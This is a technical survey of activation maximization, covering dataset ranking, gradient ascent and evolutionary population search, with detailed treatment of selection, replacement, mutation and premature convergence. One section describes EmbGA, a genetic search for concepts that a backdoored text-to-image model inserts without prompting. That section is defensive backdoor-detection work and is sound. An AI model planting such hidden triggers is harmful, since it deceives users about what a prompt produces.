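# Evolutionary and population-based search for inputs that maximally activate a neuron

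## Finding the input that excites a neuron

Activation maximization is the search for the input that makes a single neuron respond as strongly as possible. Neuroscientists apply it to cells in the visual cortex, and machine-learning researchers apply it to the units of artificial networks that process images or text. Both want to know what the neuron detects, and an input that excites it more than almost any other is a good clue. If researchers can compute how the response changes with each small change in the input, they can repeatedly adjust the input in the direction that increases the response. Sometimes they can't compute this, because the network is a living brain or because the inputs are words, which do not change by small amounts. They then often use population search, in which they maintain a set of candidate inputs, measure the neuron's response to each, keep some, and replace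 the rest with variations.

The idea of looking for the input that excites a neuron comes from physiology. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from a cat's primary visual cortex while showing the cat images on a screen, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) credits Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues with bringing the approach to artificial networks in 2009. Biologists were already using genetic algorithms to evolve images by then. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019) cites such searches from 2008 onward.

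### Neurons and SAE latents

In an artificial network, a neuron is a unit that computes a number from the input, and that number is its activation. In the brain, a neuron is a cell, or a site where an electrode records, and its activation is its firing rate while the animal looks at a picture. A language model computes a separate activation for each neuron at every token (a word or a piece of a word), so the experimenter has to choose which value to use, such as the largest one in the text.

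Many neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The single best input for such a neuron shows only one of these. A suspected cause is superposition, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) describes as a network representing more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons.

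A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Bricken and colleagues compute the activation of its $i$-th latent as

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations in one layer of the original network, $W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{b}_d$ and $\mathbf{b}_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In training, the autoencoder has to rebuild $\mathbf{h}$ from the latents while a penalty pushes most of them to zero. From a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with anywhere from 512 to 131,072 latents. Each latent yields one number per token, just as a neuron does, so the same searches work on it.

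*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU, a stricter function than ReLU that outputs zero until the sum it receives passes a learned threshold. Almost every random input therefore gives a latent activation of exactly zero, so a search that starts from random inputs has no way to distinguish candidates just below the threshold from those far below it. Scoring candidates by the sum itself solves this problem.

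### The problem and its difficulties

Write $f(x)$ for the neuron's activation on input $x$. The task is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} f(x)$$

that is, the input for which $f$ is largest. The network stays frozen and only the input changes. Researchers often maximize $f(x) - R(x)$ instead, where $R$ is a penalty on inputs that people could not interpret. For images $R$ may punish abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For text it is usually the cross-entropy of the prompt, a measure of how surprising a language model finds the text per token, and a low value is a sign of fluent writing.

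The space of possible inputs is enormous for both images and text. CaffeNet, an image classifier used in many of these experiments, takes colour images of 227 by 227 pixels, so each image consists of 154,587 numbers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{56}$ possible prompts of 12 tokens, and each prompt has about 600,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token.

The function also has many peaks. A local optimum is a candidate that no single allowed change improves, although better candidates exist elsewhere. A search that accepts only improvements stops there. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) ran Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), their population search over prompts, 60 times on one neuron of the language model Pythia-12B, starting each run from different random text. The highest activation in a run varied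 from 2.4 to 10.2. A single run that reached 2.4 would not have shown that the neuron's activation could be more than four times as high. In practice, $x^*$ is unknown, and a search returns the best input it found.

The number of measurements is also limited. A recording from a brain cell stays stable for a limited time, and a typical experiment uses between 100 and 10,000 images, according to Xiao and Kreiman. For an artificial network, the limit is computing time, since each candidate requires running the network once. With the settings of Thompson and colleagues, one EPO search scores about 77,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of those possible.

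### Ranking dataset examples

The simplest method is to run an existing collection of images or texts through the network, record the neuron's activation on each item, and sort the items by activation. The top items are the neuron's dataset examples. This method requires no search or gradients, only the ability to measure the neuron's activation.

A single scan of a dataset can serve thousands of neurons, because each run of the network gives the activation of every neuron at once. Other people can also reuse the results. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a method of writing explanations for SAE latents, took its examples from the archive of Neuronpedia, a public website that stores them, and kept up to 12 distinct ones per latent. A search, by contrast, must be run separately for each target. Thompson and colleagues reported about 200 seconds per EPO run on one graphics processor (GPU). *How Much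 Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses a set of autoencoders for the small language model Gemma-2-2B with 425,984 latents in total. At 200 seconds each, searching for all of them would keep one GPU busy for 2.7 years. This estimate is rough because the 200 seconds was measured on Pythia-12B, which is larger and slower to run. At the same rate, the 205 hand-picked latents that *ContextBench* (2025) sets as search targets would take about half a day.

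The weakness of ranking is that the collection may not contain the input that excites the neuron most. For one CaffeNet unit, Xiao and Kreiman found that the best of all 1,431,167 ImageNet images gave an activation of 40.55, while their search program, XDream, reached 72.42 after showing the unit 10,000 images. They chose that unit as an illustration, but XDream also beat the best ImageNet image for the vast majority of the units they tried, across several networks. In text, the Pythia neuron that Thompson and colleagues searched 60 times responds to phrases that introduce examples, but it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie for example", which a scan would find only if it covered a great deal of text.

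Dataset examples are also hard to interpret. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) give the example of a unit activated by a picture of a bird on a branch, which could be responding to either the bird or the branch. They add that the nine top-activating images usually shown may all show one type of input even when the neuron responds to several.

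### Climbing the gradient

The gradient of $f$ is the list of its slopes, one for each number in the input. Gradient ascent starts from a random image $x_0$ and repeats

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \,\frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, delivers all 154,587 slopes of a CaffeNet image in a single backward pass. This is what makes the method so cheap per step: without the gradient, one would have to nudge each pixel separately and measure again. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000 steps per picture. The bill still comes neuron by neuron, as with any search.

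Gradient ascent alone tends to find noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper and that strongly activates the bell-pepper unit, but in which a person sees only fine-grained static. Penalties on $R(x)$ help somewhat. An image generator, a network that turns a short vector of numbers (the image code) into a picture, works better. The search then moves through codes, each 4,096 numbers long in the generator that Nguyen and colleagues describe, and can reach only pictures that the generator can produce. Researchers later used image generators in population-based searches too.

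Backpropagation can't be used on a brain cell because it needs the strength of every connection between the input and the neuron, and nobody has that wiring diagram for a brain. The experimenter can show a picture and count spikes, but the count varies even when the picture is the same. One workaround is to fit an artificial network to the cell's recorded responses, then climb the gradient of that network. The resulting image is optimized for the model, so it must still be tested on the cell.

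Text is an odder case, because the researcher does have all the weights. What is missing is the small step. A prompt is a row of discrete tokens, and nothing lies between "dog" and "cat" that one could type. It is possible to treat each token as a vector with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else, and to compute slopes with respect to that vector. Replacing token $u$ by token $v$ at position $i$ should then change the activation by roughly

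$$f(x') - f(x) \approx g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}$$

where $g_{i,v}$ is the slope for token $v$ at that position. The estimate extends a straight line from the current prompt all the way to a different one, and the network is far from straight over such a distance. Another approach, which optimizes the continuous vectors that stand for tokens inside the model and rounds each to the nearest real token afterwards, can lose much of the activation in the rounding, as Thompson and colleagues note of earlier work. EPO therefore uses the slopes only to draw up a shortlist of promising swaps, and then runs the model on each resulting prompt to get its true activation.

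### Searching with a population

Population search needs only a score for each input. It works when the weights are unknown, when the inputs are discrete and when the measurements are noisy, but it requires more measurements.

1. Propose a set of candidates, usually at random to begin with. This set is the population.
2. Score each candidate. The score is the neuron's activation, sometimes minus a penalty.
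3. Keep some candidates on the strength of their scores, either strictly the best or a random draw that favours the better ones.
4. Replace the others with new candidates, usually altered copies or combinations of those kept, and return to step 2.

One pass through steps 2 to 4 is a generation. In the experiment on the CaffeNet unit, XDream ran for 500 generations of 20 images each, without using the network's weights or gradients. The activation climbed quickly, then levelled off at around generation 300.

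The CaffeNet result does not settle whether such a search beats a dataset scan for text. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared the two on GPU time and quality in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. EPO took 932 seconds per target. A scan of 10 million tokens took about 54 minutes, as long as three to four EPO runs, but 512 targets shared it, so it took only 6.3 seconds per target. The scan also usually found better text, with EPO doing better on only 12% of the 64 targets on which they tried it.

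Those targets, however, were whole activation patterns taken from passages of web text, not single neurons. Candidates were scored by the cosine similarity between their activation pattern and the target, which probably favors searching a corpus of similar web pages. EPO was also maximizing a slightly different version of the cosine from the one used in the final comparison. On the "example" neuron, Thompson and colleagues found the reverse, with prompts from EPO reaching higher activations than anything in 500 million tokens of text. For random directions in the model's activations, EPO did better when any prompt was allowed, but a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better when prompts had to be fluent. So search seems to help mostly by finding strange inputs that ordinary text does not contain.

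De Schamphelaere and colleagues proposed training a language model to write activating text for any target it is given. Once trained, the model produced 64 texts per target in 3.35 seconds, and the best of them scored well above the scan. Here too, a single training run serves many targets.

The type of candidate depends on the neuron and on what one wants to learn. Vision searches usually use image codes, because a random change to a code gives a different picture, whereas a random change to pixels mostly gives noise. Codes are lists of real numbers, so a search can change them by any amount and mix two of them entry by entry. For language models, the candidate is a token sequence, and the smallest change is to swap, add or delete one token.

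The candidate can also be a named concept, such as "water", or a combination, such as "water OR river". Because a concept can't be fed to a network, the experimenter needs a collection of inputs in which people or software have marked where each concept occurs. The score measures how well those marks agree with the places where the neuron is active. Network dissection, a 2017 method that Zhu and Cangelosi mention, matches neurons to concepts this way. The result is a description in words instead of an input that excites the neuron, and it can only use concepts that have been labeled.

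## Rules for keeping, varying and replacing candidates

Every population search repeats the same loop, and methods differ in a handful of decisions inside it. One generation looks like this:

```
given: a population P of N scored candidates

elite    = the e best candidates in P           # CHOICE: how many to protect
parents  = select(P)                            # CHOICE: selection rule, and how strict
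children = empty list
repeat until there are enough children:         # CHOICE: how many
    take two parents, a and b
    child = crossover(a, b), or a copy of a     # CHOICE: how to combine, how often
    child = mutate(child)                       # CHOICE: how often, how far
    score the child and add it to children
fresh    = r new random candidates, scored      # CHOICE: r, often zero
P        = replace(P, elite, children, fresh)   # CHOICE: who leaves
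store the best candidate found so far
if the best score has stalled, restart          # CHOICE: how long to wait, what to keep
```

The search can use scores to select parents and to select which candidates to remove. Many methods use them for only one of these.

A small example makes the rules easier to compare. Suppose a neuron responds to phrases that introduce examples, and the population holds five prompts with these invented activations:

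- A, "for example, the dog": 8
- B, "for example, the cat": 7
- C, "such as in Paris": 4
- D, "he said it rained": 3
- E, "under seven blue doors": 2

### Keeping the best

Greedy selection has no parameters and keeps only the highest-scoring candidate. Every new candidate is a variation on that candidate and can replace it only by scoring higher.

Beam search keeps the $w$ best candidates, extends each of them, and cuts the result back to $w$. In the example, $w=2$ keeps A and B, which differ by only one word, so the second place goes to nearly the same prompt as the first. With $w=1$, beam search is greedy selection. With $w$ so large that nothing is cut, it is exhaustive search, which is infeasible for all but very short prompts. Genetic algorithms make the same cut, called truncation selection, but fill the free places with random variations instead of systematic extensions.

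Elitism supplements other rules by copying the $e$ best candidates unchanged into the next generation. Setting $e=0$ removes this protection, while $e=N$ keeps the population from ever changing. Elitism guarantees that the best score in the population never falls if scores are exact, but not if the neuron's responses are noisy, because a candidate may then be kept for a single reading that happened to be high.

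A search can also keep one winner for each of several objectives. Given scores $s_1,\dots,s_m$, it keeps

$$x_k=\arg\max_{x\in P}s_k(x),\qquad k=1,\dots,m$$

With $m=1$, this is the same as greedy selection. With more objectives, C could survive despite its activation of 4 if it were the most fluent of the five prompts. Fewer than $m$ candidates may survive, because one candidate can score highest on several objectives. EPO uses this rule, with a different weight on fluency in each objective.

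### Choosing survivors by chance

In tournament selection, the search draws $t$ candidates at random, and the best of them wins a place. It repeats the draw until it has enough winners. Number the candidates from 1 (best) to $N$ (worst), and let each entrant go back into the pool before the next draw. Candidate $j$ then wins a given tournament with probability

$$p_j=\left(\frac{N-j+1}{N}\right)^t-\left(\frac{N-j}{N}\right)^t$$

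The first term is the chance that no entrant is better than $j$. The second is the chance that all entrants are worse than $j$, in which case $j$ did not take part.

With $t=2$ and two places to fill, the first tournament might pit C against E and the second B against D. C and B then survive, and A is lost without competing. The chance of losing A this way is 41%, and elitism with $e=1$ removes it. With $t=1$ the choice is random, and with a very large $t$ the rule almost always picks A. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) points out that rescaling the scores does not affect a tournament, because only their order counts.

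How strict is a given tournament size? *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) lists two common measures. Selection intensity is the rise in the mean score from one round of selection. Takeover time is the number of generations the best candidate needs to fill the population with its own copies when nothing creates new candidates. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, derived the takeover time for tournaments. If a fraction $Q$ of the population is worse than the best candidate, a tournament produces another such candidate only when all $t$ entrants come from that fraction, so $Q$ becomes $Q^t$ after one generation. Starting from a single copy of the best, takeover needs about

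$$\frac{\ln N+\ln(\ln N)}{\ln t}$$

generations. For a population of 256 this comes to roughly 10 generations with $t=2$ and fewer than 3 with $t=16$.

Proportional selection, the oldest of these rules, gives each candidate a chance in proportion to its score $s_i$:

$$p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

A has a chance of 8/24, or 33%, at each draw, and E has 8%. The rule needs positive scores, and it fails when every score is zero, which is the usual starting position for an SAE latent. The chances also change if a constant is added to every score. Adding 100 to all five makes them 21% for A and 19% for E, although A still leads by 6 points. Raising the scores to a power $k$ first controls how strongly the rule favors high scores, from random choice at $k=0$ to greedy selection at very large $k$. By Goldberg and Deb's formula, the plain rule has a takeover time of about 1,400 generations in a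 population of 256 with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The selection pressure fades as the population improves, because a candidate's advantage is its score divided by the average.

Linear ranking avoids the problem by replacing scores with ranks. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, give the formula as

$$p_i=\frac{2-\beta}{N}+\frac{2\,\mathrm{rank}_i\,(\beta-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

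where the worst candidate has rank 0 and the best has rank $N-1$. Setting $\beta=1$ gives random choice. At the other end, $\beta=2$ gives the five prompts chances of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0%, exactly those of a tournament between two different candidates.

Survival depends on how candidates are drawn as well as on their selection probabilities. Roulette-wheel sampling makes $N$ separate draws. When all candidates have the same positive score, each one misses every draw with probability $(1-1/N)^N$, which is about 37% in a large population, so chance alone removes more than a third of the candidates in each generation. Stochastic universal sampling spins the wheel once and selects the candidates at $N$ evenly spaced pointers, so when scores are equal, every candidate is selected exactly once.

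Softmax selection, also known as Boltzmann selection, uses

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. As $T$ approaches zero the rule becomes greedy, and as $T$ grows it becomes random choice. Negative scores cause no trouble, and adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Multiplying the scores does matter: doubling them has the same effect as halving $T$. A temperature that suits a neuron with activations near 5 will therefore be far too low for one that reaches 70.

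With $T=2$, the five prompts' chances of being picked on each draw are 53, 32, 7, 4 and 3%. The algorithm lays these shares end to end between 0 and 1 and draws a random number for each survivor. A draw of 0.31 falls in A's share and 0.90 falls in C's, so A and C survive. Another pair of draws could easily have picked A twice.

The table gives each prompt's chance of being selected in a single draw. The last column shows the expected score of a survivor, compared with an average of 4.8 for the whole population.

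| Rule | A (8) | B (7) | C (4) | D (3) | E (2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | kept | – | – | – | – | 8.0 |
| Beam, $w=2$ | kept | kept | – | – | – | 7.5 |
| Tournament, $t=2$ | 36% | 28% | 20% | 12% | 4% | 6.1 |
| Tournament, $t=3$ | 49% | 30% | 15% | 6% | 1% | 6.8 |
| Softmax, $T=0.5$ | 88% | 12% | <1% | <1% | <1% | 7.9 |
| Softmax, $T=2$ | 53% | 32% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 7.0 |
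| Softmax, $T=10$ | 27% | 24% | 18% | 16% | 15% | 5.3 |

Tournament and softmax selection can be equally strict on average and still treat individual candidates differently. If candidates A and B both score about 7, with A slightly ahead, and C scores 4, softmax selects B almost as often as A and C much less often, because its probabilities depend on the differences between scores. A tournament uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the gap between B and C has no effect.

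A search can also change $T$ as it runs, starting high and ending low. This is the idea of simulated annealing, an optimization method that accepts many bad moves early and few later. Kitagata and Inoue (2010), in *A Gibbs distribution that learns from GA dynamics*, work out a simple case. If $1/T$ rises in step with time, each candidate's share of the population changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(s_i-\bar s)$$

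where $\bar s$ is the current average score. Candidates above the average spread, candidates below it shrink, and the speed depends on the distance from the average. *LLM Genetic Feature Engineering* (2026) applies a temperature of this kind to choosing parts of candidate programs for crossover, and also divides the scores by a constant to bring them to the scale of $T$. The difficulty is choosing the schedule, which *Cauchy Annealing Schedule* gives as the reason that practitioners seldom use Boltzmann selection.

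### Deciding who leaves

The simplest replacement rule swaps the whole population for its children. Selection then happens only when parents are chosen, and without elitism the best candidate can be lost.

The opposite arrangement adds one child at a time and removes the worst member, which makes selection very strict. Goldberg and Deb analysed one such program, Genitor, and found that copies of the best candidate multiply by at least $e\approx2.72$ for every $N$ children, even if the program picks parents at random. With the strictest linear ranking of parents, the factor is $e^2\approx7.39$. By comparison, a tournament of two at most doubles the copies in a generation.

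Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, combined selection and replacement in one step. They sampled two candidates, scored the image each produced against a line of text, and overwrote the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. Each run had 100,000 of these contests. If scores were exact, the best candidate would never lose, so the method would always preserve it, a property called elitism. But they randomly distorted each image before scoring it, so a good candidate could lose because of an unfavorable distortion.

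Crowding aims to have each child replace a similar candidate. In Kenneth De Jong's 1975 version, the child replaces the most similar member of a random sample of the population, whatever their scores. The sample size is called the crowding factor. With a factor of 1, the child replaces a random candidate, and with a factor of $N$, the population size, it replaces the most similar candidate in the whole population. Small samples often contain nothing similar to the child, so it replaces a dissimilar candidate. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, attribute the method's weak results on functions with many peaks to these replacement errors. Restricted tournament selection draws the same kind of sample, but the child replaces the most similar member only if it has a better score.

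Deterministic crowding, due to Samir Mahfoud, needs no sample because a child usually resembles its parents. Two parents $a,b$ produce two children $c,d$, and the search pairs them so that the competitors are as close as possible. With $D$ as the distance between two candidates, $a$ meets $c$ and $b$ meets $d$ if

$$D(a,c)+D(b,d)\le D(a,d)+D(b,c)$$

and otherwise $a$ meets $d$ and $b$ meets $c$. Each child takes its opponent's place if it scores higher.

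Suppose C has a child, "such as in Rome", that scores 5. The child replaces C, although A and B both score higher. Now suppose A has a child, "for example, the cow", that scores 7.5. This child is discarded because A scores higher, although it beats the other four members. If the search removed the worst member instead, the child would have replaced E, and three of the five prompts would then have begun with "for example, the".

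Without crossover, deterministic crowding becomes $N$ independent lineages, as *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) observes. This amounts to running $N$ greedy searches in parallel. The version analysed there also accepts a child that scores the same as its parent. This matters when a neuron's response is flat, because a search that accepts ties can move among inputs that all score zero, while one that requires improvement stays at the same input until it happens to generate a better one.

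Two other methods protect diversity by changing the scores before selection. Fitness sharing divides a candidate's score by a count of its neighbours:

$$s_i'=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j h(D_{ij})},\qquad h(D)=\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{D}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $D_{ij}$ is the distance between candidates $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma$ is the distance beyond which two candidates no longer count as neighbours. The sum includes the candidate itself, so a candidate with no neighbours keeps its full score. Clearing uses the same kind of neighbourhood but keeps the score of its best member or members and resets the others, usually to zero. If the neighbourhood is tiny, neither method changes the scores of distinct candidates. If it covers the whole space, clearing with one winner per neighbourhood becomes greedy selection. Sareni and Krähenbühl call the choice of $\sigma$ the major flaw of sharing, because a good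 value depends on the distance between peaks, which nobody knows in advance.

### Making new candidates

Mutation makes a new candidate by slightly changing an existing one, which gives selection more to choose from. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, a common rule replaces each token with a random one with probability $m$, which changes about $nm$ tokens on average. With $n=10$ and $m=0.1$, that average is one token per child, but 35% of children receive no mutation. At $m=1$, the child is a random prompt unrelated to its parent. For an image code, the search adds random noise to every number. Noise of typical size $\sigma$ moves a code of 4,096 numbers by a distance of about $64\sigma$, since the distance grows with the square root of the length. Some evolution strategies, such as covariance matrix adaptation, also adjust the shape of this noise during the search.

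Crossover combines two parents. If each position of the child comes from one parent or the other, and $D$ counts the positions at which two prompts differ, then

$$D(a,\text{child})+D(b,\text{child})=D(a,b)$$

The size of the change therefore depends on how much the parents differ. A and C differ in all four words, and a child that takes two from each could read "for example, in Paris". A and B differ in one word, so their only possible children are copies of A and B. Crossover makes large changes while the population is diverse, but no changes once it is uniform. For image codes, a search can also average the parents, which places the child on the straight line between them.

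Random replacement fills $r$ places in each generation with new random candidates, generated without using anything the search has found. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a new prompt will almost certainly differ from every existing one at every position, which is the largest possible move. If $r=N$, the method is random search. New candidates also tend to score below those improved over many generations, so strict selection removes them before they can produce better descendants.

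A restart does the same to the whole population at once, which gives the newcomers time to develop without competition from the old candidates. Its parameters are how long to wait after the last improvement and how many old candidates to carry over. Carrying over none is the same as starting an independent run. The search has to store its best result separately to avoid losing it.

### EmbGA, a complete example

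*Beyond the Prompt* (Zheng and Fang, October 2026) combines most of these parts in EmbGA, a genetic algorithm that looks for things a text-to-image model draws even though the prompt doesn't mention them. For example, an attacker can train such a model to always draw a president in a red tie for the prompt "President is writing a speech for the nation". Given the prompt and a set of the resulting images, EmbGA searches for a few extra tokens that describe what the images show but the prompt leaves out.

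The target is not a neuron. The score comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn texts and images into vectors, with matching pairs pointing in similar directions. If $\hat u_c$ is the vector of the prompt followed by candidate $c$, and $\hat v_I$ is the vector of image $I$, both scaled to length 1, the score over a set $\mathcal I$ of images is

$$S(c)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal I}\hat u_c\cdot\hat v_I$$

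The search uses only the value of this score and no gradient, so a neuron's activation could take its place. It runs as follows:

1. Draw a population of random token sequences and score them. In the main experiment there are 4,000 sequences of ten tokens.
2. Choose two different parents, each through a tournament of three. The winner comes from the better half of the population seven times out of eight.
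3. Look up each token's embedding $E$, the vector that represents it inside CLIP. At every position $i$, blend the parents' embeddings into $r_iE(a_i)+(1-r_i)E(b_i)$, with $r_i$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Do this twice, with fresh random numbers, to get two children.
4. With probability 0.1 at each position, move the blended vector $o$ towards a random token $v$, to $\alpha o+(1-\alpha)E(v)$, with $\alpha$ again uniform between 0 and 1.
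5. Replace each vector by the nearest real token, and score the two children.
6. After producing as many children as there are candidates, update the population by deterministic crowding. A child replaces its more similar parent only if it scores higher.

Steps 3 to 5 are new. Swapping one token for a random one can ruin a good prompt, and Zheng and Fang wanted a smaller change. To test this, they built DiscreteGA, which has the same selection, replacement, population size and mutation rate as EmbGA but works on the tokens directly. They tried both on six hidden concepts, with 500 images for each. EmbGA had the highest average CLIP score of the seven methods compared, three of which use gradients. When they cut the population to 100 and limited the other methods to match, EmbGA scored only slightly higher than DiscreteGA, and two of the gradient methods scored higher than EmbGA.

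It is less clear that smaller steps explain the advantage. Unless a third token lies near the line between two embeddings, step 5 returns one of the two original tokens for any point on that line. About half of all mutations would then change nothing, and the other half would insert a random token, as in DiscreteGA. This would halve the real mutation rate, which may account for part of EmbGA's stability at high nominal rates. Blending would likewise reduce to picking each token from one parent or the other. DiscreteGA instead joins half of one parent to half of the other (midpoint crossover), so the two programs also differ in how finely they mix parents. Counting how often step 5 returns a third token would largely settle whether EmbGA takes smaller steps.

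Zheng and Fang also credit crowding with preventing any single lineage from taking over. This is strictly true only without crossover. In EmbGA, a child that replaces one parent can carry tokens from the other, so a successful token can still spread through the population. Their ablations, experiments that swap out one part at a time, cover crossover, mutation and population size, but not tournaments or crowding. DiscreteGA also uses tournaments and crowding, so the results do not show how much either contributes.

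A high score also did not guarantee a readable answer. A language model rated each recovered token 1 if it named the hidden concept, 0.5 if it hinted at it and 0 if it was unrelated. EmbGA averaged 0.088 with the large population, equivalent to slightly less than one correct token in a sequence of ten, and DiscreteGA averaged 0.059.

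## How greedy and stochastic selection fail

Greedy selection fails when reaching the best input requires keeping candidates that score poorly. Stochastic selection can keep such candidates, but it can also discard the best one by chance. Noisy measurements can make both methods select the wrong candidates. Each failure occurs in cases small enough to calculate.

### A trap for beam search

Suppose the candidates are sets of one or two tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Five decoy tokens each add 2 to the score. Two others, $x$ and $y$, add 1 each when apart but score 10 together. The other 93 tokens add nothing. There are 100 single tokens and 4,950 pairs, so trying every candidate takes 5,050 evaluations.

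A beam of width 5 scores the single tokens and keeps the five decoys. It then extends each decoy with the 99 other tokens, which takes 495 more evaluations, and ends with a pair of decoys that scores 4. It never tries $x$ and $y$ together, because it dropped both after the first step. A beam of width 6 also keeps either $x$ or $y$, and extending that token finds the pair that scores 10, after 694 evaluations in total.

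The beam width needed depends on the number of decoys, which the experimenter doesn't know. With 40 decoys, the beam would need 41 places and about 4,200 evaluations, not many fewer than trying every input would take.

Another option is to keep the four best tokens and fill the fifth place at random from the other 96. Each draw produces $x$ or $y$ with a chance of 2/96, and over 48 draws the chance of getting at least one of them is

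$$1-\left(\frac{94}{96}\right)^{48}\approx 64\%$$

Extending 48 random tokens takes 4,752 evaluations, so filling a sixth place by score takes far fewer evaluations here. A random place has the advantage that its chance of picking $x$ stays the same however many decoys there are. But it helps only if the search extends the randomly chosen token before comparing it with the decoys. On its own, $x$ scores 1 and a decoy scores 2, so a search that adds $x$ to the pool and then cuts by score removes it immediately.

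The search can also choose all five survivors at random, with better odds for higher scores. The table compares ways of choosing five survivors after the first step, none of which requires more compute than the beam of 5.

| Rule for the five places | Chance that $x$ or $y$ survives |
|---|---|
| Five best | 0% |
| Four best, one random | 2% |
| Five random | 10% |
| Tournament, $t=2$ | 17% |
| Tournament, $t=16$ | 49% |
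| Softmax, $T=0.68$ | 20% |
| Proportional to score | 60% |

A tournament size of 16 and a temperature of 0.68 are the best settings for this example. Weaker selection draws more of the 93 useless tokens, and stronger selection draws more decoys. Proportional selection does well because tokens that score zero are never drawn, but adding 1 to every score would lower its figure from 60% to 17%.

A search that always holds a full pair and swaps one token at a time can get stuck in the same way. A pair of decoys has 196 neighbours, and none of them scores above 4, so the pair is a local optimum. To escape, the search must first accept a decoy with $x$, which scores 3, and then swap the decoy for $y$, which raises the score to 10. Simulated annealing can accept the first step, but five swaps then improve the score, and four of them lead back to two decoys. A search that takes the first improvement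 it finds therefore has a one in five chance of reaching 10, while one that scores all the neighbours and takes the best always reaches it.

### Premature convergence

Even a search that starts with varied candidates can lose that variety within a few generations. Under Goldberg and Deb's takeover formula, tournaments of two fill a population of 40 with copies of the best candidate in about 7 generations. A population of 400 would delay takeover only to about 11 generations, and each generation would take ten times as much computation.

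Goldberg and Deb caution that the takeover time is not the time a genetic algorithm needs to find the best possible candidate, because the algorithm first has to assemble that candidate. They suggest using the takeover time as a rough guide to how long a search can run before it must rely mainly on mutation to explore. A 500-generation search like XDream's would spend nearly all its time past that point unless something else maintained diversity.

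This can happen even when the candidates differ slightly, because the descendants of one early leader can fill the population. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (2021) analyses this on TwoMax, a test function that scores a string of bits by its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger. It therefore has one peak at all ones and another at all zeros. The algorithm adds one child at a time and removes the worst candidate. Once the best candidate has a clear lead, its side takes over after a number of children proportional to $N\log N$, unless the search finds something equally good on the other side. The descendants of the other candidates almost never catch up.

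On TwoMax both peaks are equally high, so a search that settles on either one can still reach the maximum. A neuron may have one peak much higher than another, and an early lead is weak evidence of which peak is higher. The paper recommends choosing parents by inverse rank, so that the worst candidates reproduce most often. The search still favors good candidates, because removing the worst candidate after each child is already strong selection.

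Convergence also removes useful parts of candidates. If a prompt contains one token that strongly excites the neuron and several that slightly reduce its response, selection copies the whole prompt, so the slightly harmful tokens spread with the good one. Better alternatives for those positions may disappear from the population before selection can favour them. Goldberg and Deb point out that the search must then wait for mutation to restore them, and the wait grows exponentially with the number of parts that must return together.

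For a 12-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, a random one-token change has a 1 in 600,000 chance of making one particular swap. A random two-token change has about a 1 in 165 billion chance of making two particular swaps. With a budget of 77,000 prompts, roughly what one EPO search scores, blind mutation would find even the single swap only about 12% of the time.

One remedy is weaker selection. *On the Influence of Selection Operators on Performances in Cellular Genetic Algorithms* (2008) studies populations laid out on a grid, where candidates compete only with their neighbours. In tournaments of two, the worse candidate won with a set probability. Raising that probability lengthened the average takeover time (how long the best candidate takes to fill the population) over 1,000 simulations, so weaker candidates had longer to produce something better. Goldberg and Deb suggest starting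 with weak selection and strengthening it gradually, which lets the most important parts spread first without forcing out the others. They also discuss dividing the population into groups that occasionally exchange good candidates. Dividing the population helps only if crossover can combine the right parts from different groups, and they warn that some problems make this difficult.

### Lucky readings

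A brain cell's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. If an experimenter shows it 40 equally good images once each, one will still get the highest reading because of this variation. If the errors are normally distributed, the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* put that reading, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the true response. The excess grows slowly with the number of images, reaching about 3.85 standard deviations for 10,000.

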